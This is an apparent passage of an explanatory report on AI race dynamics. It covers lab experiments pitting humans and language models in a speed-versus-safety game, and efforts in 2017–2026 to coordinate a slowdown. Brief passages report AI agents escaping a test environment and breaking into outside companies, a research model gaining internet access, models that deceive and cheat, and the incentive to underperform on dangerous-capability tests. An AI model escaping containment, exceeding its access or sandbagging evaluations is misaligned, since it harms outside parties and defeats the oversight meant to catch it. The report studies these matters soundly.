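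About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary teams were not detailed enough to meet a common standard for designing drugs, partly because of racing. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that this later work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. However, racing also gave other scientists a rough structure to work with some months earlier.

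The biologists hurried even though finishing second still brought rewards. Hill and Stein (2023) found in an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that losing a race made a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, although winners received more attention. AI companies can also share a market, but the biologists' behaviour suggests that they would still feel pressure to hurry.

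### An AI race for a £2 prize

Structural biologists risk publishing a poor model of a protein, which is a long way from risking a disaster. In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which puts the choice between speed and safety directly to people. (Han was also the lead author of the 2019 model of a race in many rounds, on which the game is based.) Pairs of online participants played rival companies. In each round both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

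| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

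Here is an invented race that ends after round five, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 6.5 |

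B wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. B played unsafe in three of the five rounds, so B has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all and gets 69.4 points on average. A keeps 6.6. If B had played safe in the last round, the two would have tied, each with 57 points and a 24 per cent chance of losing them, or 43.3 on average. B's last unsafe move therefore gained B about 26 points on average and lost A about 37. B would still have gained from it if the maximum risk had been 90 per cent. B could not know that round five would be the last, but the same temptation arises in any round when the players are level.

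Over a whole race, the incentives depend on the maximum risk. These are the average payoffs for players who never change their minds:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the table describes an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. But real players can switch between safe and unsafe moves during the race. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent risk and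 brings an average of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. After the first round, participants chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

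They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. A simple comparison with the other groups cannot show that lower risk caused this, because the three groups played at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that allowed for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

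The findings in the paper's title came from further analysis after the main predictions had failed, so they are more likely to be flukes. The two researchers acknowledge this by calling them exploratory. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest regression. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe to 65 per cent.

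Even this result depends somewhat on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although those differences could themselves have begun when one player provoked the other early on.

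The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without adjusting for each player's first move, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113), and in simpler versions of the analysis its sign is reversed. For a player who has just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea, from the model by Stafford and colleagues, that the player who is behind is the dangerous one.

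People were also much less consistent than the theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy successful strategies. When success strongly influences which strategies players copy, the model predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. It comes close to what people did only when that influence is very weak. Most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained.

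### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a team that included both researchers had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small and cheap, play the game in two-player races (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). To explain the averages, the team also trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move and measured how much its predictions relied on each piece of information.

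| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Size of the lead |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, in effect |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Size of the lead, but only weakly |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last move |
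| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano's averages were close to those of humans, but the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for humans and 7 per cent for the model. Someone who used the model to test a policy of showing rivals each other's precautions might therefore conclude that it was useless, when it could have worked on people.

The measure of predictive weight can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Both sides in its races behaved this way, so their moves matched without either having to react to the other. This made Claude Opus 5 appear, on this measure, to respond strongly to its opponent.

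People's play also varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

A model can also return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those that required working out the current state of a race and 17 per cent of those that required calculating an average payoff. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and found that the story around the game changed how the model played when P meant safe but not when Q did. The full set of checks covered only Qwen, so it is unclear how well the other seven models understood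 the game.

The races with three to five players do not show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. They used only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to attribute to the number of players alone.

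Instructions had a far larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of averse to it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that a company using such models to make decisions would set much of the models' caution by how it described their job, perhaps without meaning to. The result is weak evidence about how human executives behave.

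### From the laboratory to companies and states

The laboratory race cannot show how much competition itself reduces caution, because every participant had a rival. The biologists provide better evidence on that question. They worked in teams for months or years with their careers at stake, and they did worse work when they had more reason to fear being beaten. The laboratory race's £2 prize is therefore less of a concern, since competition also affected work when the stakes were higher. But 0.4 standard deviations of protein quality cannot be converted into a probability of an AI disaster.

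A bigger difference is who is harmed. In the experiment a setback hurt only the winner, so a player could avoid all risk by losing. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the most successful strategy in the researchers' model was to stay half a step behind an unsafe rival. An AI company that falls behind can still be harmed by a rival's disaster. Shared harm gives a developer a reason to fear its rivals' recklessness, but it also means that much of the damage from the developer's own recklessness falls on others. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

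Organisations may also behave differently from individuals. A company has safety staff who can object and lawyers who worry about lawsuits, but its investors and launch date create pressure to move quickly. Its managers can overrule a risk assessment, as one at Google did with Bard, whereas each participant in the experiments decided alone, choosing between two buttons. States differ even more from the participants, who always knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. National leaders act on intelligence that may be wrong, as the American estimates of Soviet missiles were.

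The participants also saw every move their opponent made, and this may be the most important difference. If AI companies respond to each other as the participants seemed to, a careful move by one should encourage care in the other. But a company can easily see that a rival has released a model early, and can rarely see how much testing the rival did or which releases it delayed. Haste could therefore spread between companies more easily than caution.

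## Attempts to slow AI development together, 2017 to December 2026

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or states slow AI development together. If they agree in advance what each will do and let the others check that they do it, each can see when its rivals are being cautious as well as when they are rushing. People have proposed versions of this since 2017, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for it.

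### From Asilomar to Seoul

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. The fifth was that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk endorsed the principles. But the principles set no safety standards, so nobody could tell whether a team had broken the fifth. Their main effect was to express concern about cutting corners on safety in words that companies could adopt, as OpenAI did in its charter a year later.

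In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed while he was setting up xAI, and no leading laboratory stopped. The letter probably helped to interest politicians in AI risk, though the release of ChatGPT had already done much to interest them. They held their first summit on the subject that November.

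*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI later in 2023, called for a developer to stop some of its work if tests showed that its model had a dangerous capability. It would tell other developers, who would stop similar work too. They would all start again once they had studied the danger and put safeguards in place. In a survey of 51 experts from the same period, 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The first company's rivals would have a less obvious reason to stop, since their own models might have passed the tests.

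In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. However, each company chose its own limits. The commitments gave outsiders written rules to hold companies to, but there is little sign that they changed the pace of any company's work.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 130,000 people signed, but the companies kept developing AI.

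### Asking for a brake

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that AI might be close to designing its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Quartz reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. That does not mean progress was eight times as fast, and in a company survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

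Clark and Favaro wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to pause under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They did not offer to pause alone, because they thought this would only change who was in the lead. They also described the main obstacle, writing that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares that same week, and it gave up nothing by proposing a pause that depended on its rivals' agreement. Raising the subject early was still sensible, since an inspection system could take years to build.

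In July OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into outside companies. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

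They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. People who thought it was too early to act, or who saw the danger differently, could still agree that the tools should exist. Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

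If the AI race is an assurance game, in which restraint depends on trust, a public statement from people at four rival companies could help simply by giving evidence that many of them would prefer restraint. But most of the signatories do not decide when their company releases a model, and the statement gave American companies no new reason to trust Chinese ones.

Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet. At about the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).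 *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as adding that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until laboratories shared safety standards.

### Amodei's plan

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for going slower. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July breach, which had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers.

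He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because developers would not have known how to use the time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn much more from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Being able to learn more from the models is a good reason to value time more in 2026 than in 2023, but waiting until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying also leaves less time to arrange a slowdown.

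His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
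3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators such access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Grech (2026) remarks in *Dario Is Right* that these three words required nothing of Musk. Altman's reply at least included a promise that outsiders could check.

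### Objections from both capitals

President Trump rejected the plan as a gift to China. According to Grech, on 14 September he called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some Chinese commentators also objected, because they saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Each objection applies to a different step of the plan. If the democracies slowed down alone, as in the second step, China could use the time to catch up, and a lead of seven or eight months would not last long. If China joined in the third step while the United States kept its export controls, an agreement could keep China in second place. Amodei gave the Chinese critics some support by promising that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A plan that satisfied both governments would probably have to offer China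 something in return for accepting a limit, such as better access to chips, which is the concession Amodei least wants to make.

American critics doubted that a company should be setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader has an interest in a rule that stops others from overtaking it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

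The money at stake makes any slowdown harder. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown could hurt millions of people who have never worked for an AI company or invested directly in one.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law of 1890, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly is the kind it is meant to prevent. In 1969 the US government sued the country's largest carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment to reduce air pollution, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. Companies also can't easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from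 unsafe buildings.

Amodei knew about the problem and had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treated Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, in an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also used the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They did not rely on leaked documents or claim that the companies' safety concerns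 were fake.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, because companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is not obviously a promise to improve models more slowly. The companies could also point to the powerful models they have released since September, which would show how little they had slowed down.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. An exemption could give companies cover to discuss prices or customers as well as safety. The danger seems smaller if a government official attends the talks and publishes what the companies agree to, though nobody has yet set up talks of this kind.

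### A second pause and a White House pact

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

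The two pauses are among the clearest cases of a leading company stopping frontier work because of a safety problem, and neither did OpenAI obvious commercial damage. They are weaker evidence that companies can slow down together, because OpenAI acted alone and in response to failures of its own systems, and the second pause lasted less than two weeks. A company has a strong reason to stop when its own model escapes, but less reason when the danger is still a forecast or was found in another company's model.

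During the second pause, on 29 September, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

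The accord spread the idea of outside evaluators to companies that had not promised them, but it did not limit the speed of development. OpenAI launched a new personal assistant on the same day. A company can pause its most advanced training and still use its existing models to compete hard for customers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

A few days before the accord, Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Beijing made no immediate comment, though Xi said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

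A communication channel could be useful even between governments that do not intend to slow down. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. They also agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer, but they had been negotiating a ban for years, and the hotline itself did not limit either side's weapons.

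American officials made clear they did not want the dialogue to lead to common rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi urged countries to coordinate. It is unclear whether the exchange due by then took place.

Xi's position may be sincere, since China already regulates its chatbots strictly and its official framework on AI risks covers loss of human control. But it also suits China, which is several months behind and so has less to lose from rules that slow the leader. Chinese leaders could show more clearly that they want a slowdown by offering to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

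### What the companies did next

By December each of the three leading American companies had released or opened up something new.

| Company | Position in September | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for slower progress and promised access for outside evaluators | Evaluators began work; Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November |
| OpenAI | Agreed on pacing and promised similar access | Second training pause; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November; personal agents opened to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December |
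| Google | Signed the White House accord | Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an independent ranking in October |

None of these releases broke a specific promise. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and no company had named a maximum rate, so the pledges are hard to break or to check.

The models themselves show no sign of a slowdown. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year. It then rose from 169 (GPT-6 Astra) to 174 (Fable 5.2) in about two months, when the earlier trend would have added two to three points. One jump is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Developing a model also takes months, so a decision made in September might not affect releases until 2027.

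METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic was therefore moving faster than before, even though it had asked everyone to slow down. It could argue that it would have moved even faster without its precautions, but outsiders cannot measure that.

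The assessment was also an early test of what outsiders can learn from a company's internal data. METR judged that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since knowing how a rival got faster can feed a race. The redactions also mean that the public and Anthropic's competitors have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence.

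OpenAI, too, was trying to automate research while it talked about pacing. In September it announced that it had built what it called an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such systems could produce the acceleration that the July statement warned about, though OpenAI might also use them for safety research.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and would pace progress at the frontier. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He also admitted a tension in his company's strategy, because being ahead gives it more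 influence over its rivals' safety practices but speeds up the whole field.

### What a slowdown would need

Rivals can rely on a slowdown only if it has a limit they can measure, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, legal permission for competitors to agree to it, and a response to cheating, but few of these exist.

| | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
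| Measurable limit | Several proposals, none adopted | None |
| Verification | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, promised at OpenAI | None, only a planned channel for incidents |
| Legal permission | No antitrust waiver and a pending lawsuit | Governments can make their own agreements |
| Response to cheating | No penalties for going too fast | None agreed |

The easiest limits to measure are physical. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of data centres each may add, arguing that recursive self-improvement depends on huge amounts of new computing. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and power lines. But a gigawatt of American chips does more computing than a gigawatt of Chinese ones, so the two governments would argue over what counted as equal. A cap on new capacity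 would also leave companies free to use their existing data centres more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, and at that rate the same budget would soon buy far more automated research.

A limit on the speed of progress would address what Amodei fears more directly, but that speed is much harder to measure. METR needed a company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving, and could do so only for well-specified tasks. A limit based on dangerous capabilities, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, depends on good tests, and developers would have an incentive to make their models do badly on them.

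Verification raises different problems at home and abroad. An evaluator based in Anthropic's offices can read internal messages and question engineers. Neither government would give the other's experts such access to its most valuable technology. Arms inspectors have sometimes verified compliance with less. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the gates without seeing how the missiles were made.

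An AI version would have to check how a developer used its chips without revealing the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the results matched the snapshots. The method works only if inspectors know where nearly all the advanced chips are, and years of smuggling have made that doubtful. Clark and Favaro write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". No government relies on such a system yet.

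Legal permission is the easiest of the four to provide, because Congress could pass a narrow exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about government enforcement but would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where, according to Constantin, companies have nobody to ask for one. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies could obey it without agreeing with one another.

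How to respond to cheating has received the least attention. Within one country, a government could fine a company or shut down its training. Between countries, the obvious penalty would be to cut off chips, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead offer to relax the controls for as long as China kept to an agreement. The remaining response is for the other side to start racing again. Whether this deters cheating depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a violation.

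The payoffs from the first table in this account give a rough idea of how quickly that would have to be. Suppose two developers each earn 3 a month while both are careful. A secret cheat earns 4 a month until its rival finds out, after which both rush and earn 1. If the chance that the race continues from one month to the next is δ, and discovery takes k months, cheating does not pay as long as

δ^k ≥ 1/3

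In an invented example, inspectors have up to ten months to catch a cheat if the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, but only three if the chance is 30 per cent. Faster progress makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to keep, because the cheat is more likely to have won before anyone can respond.
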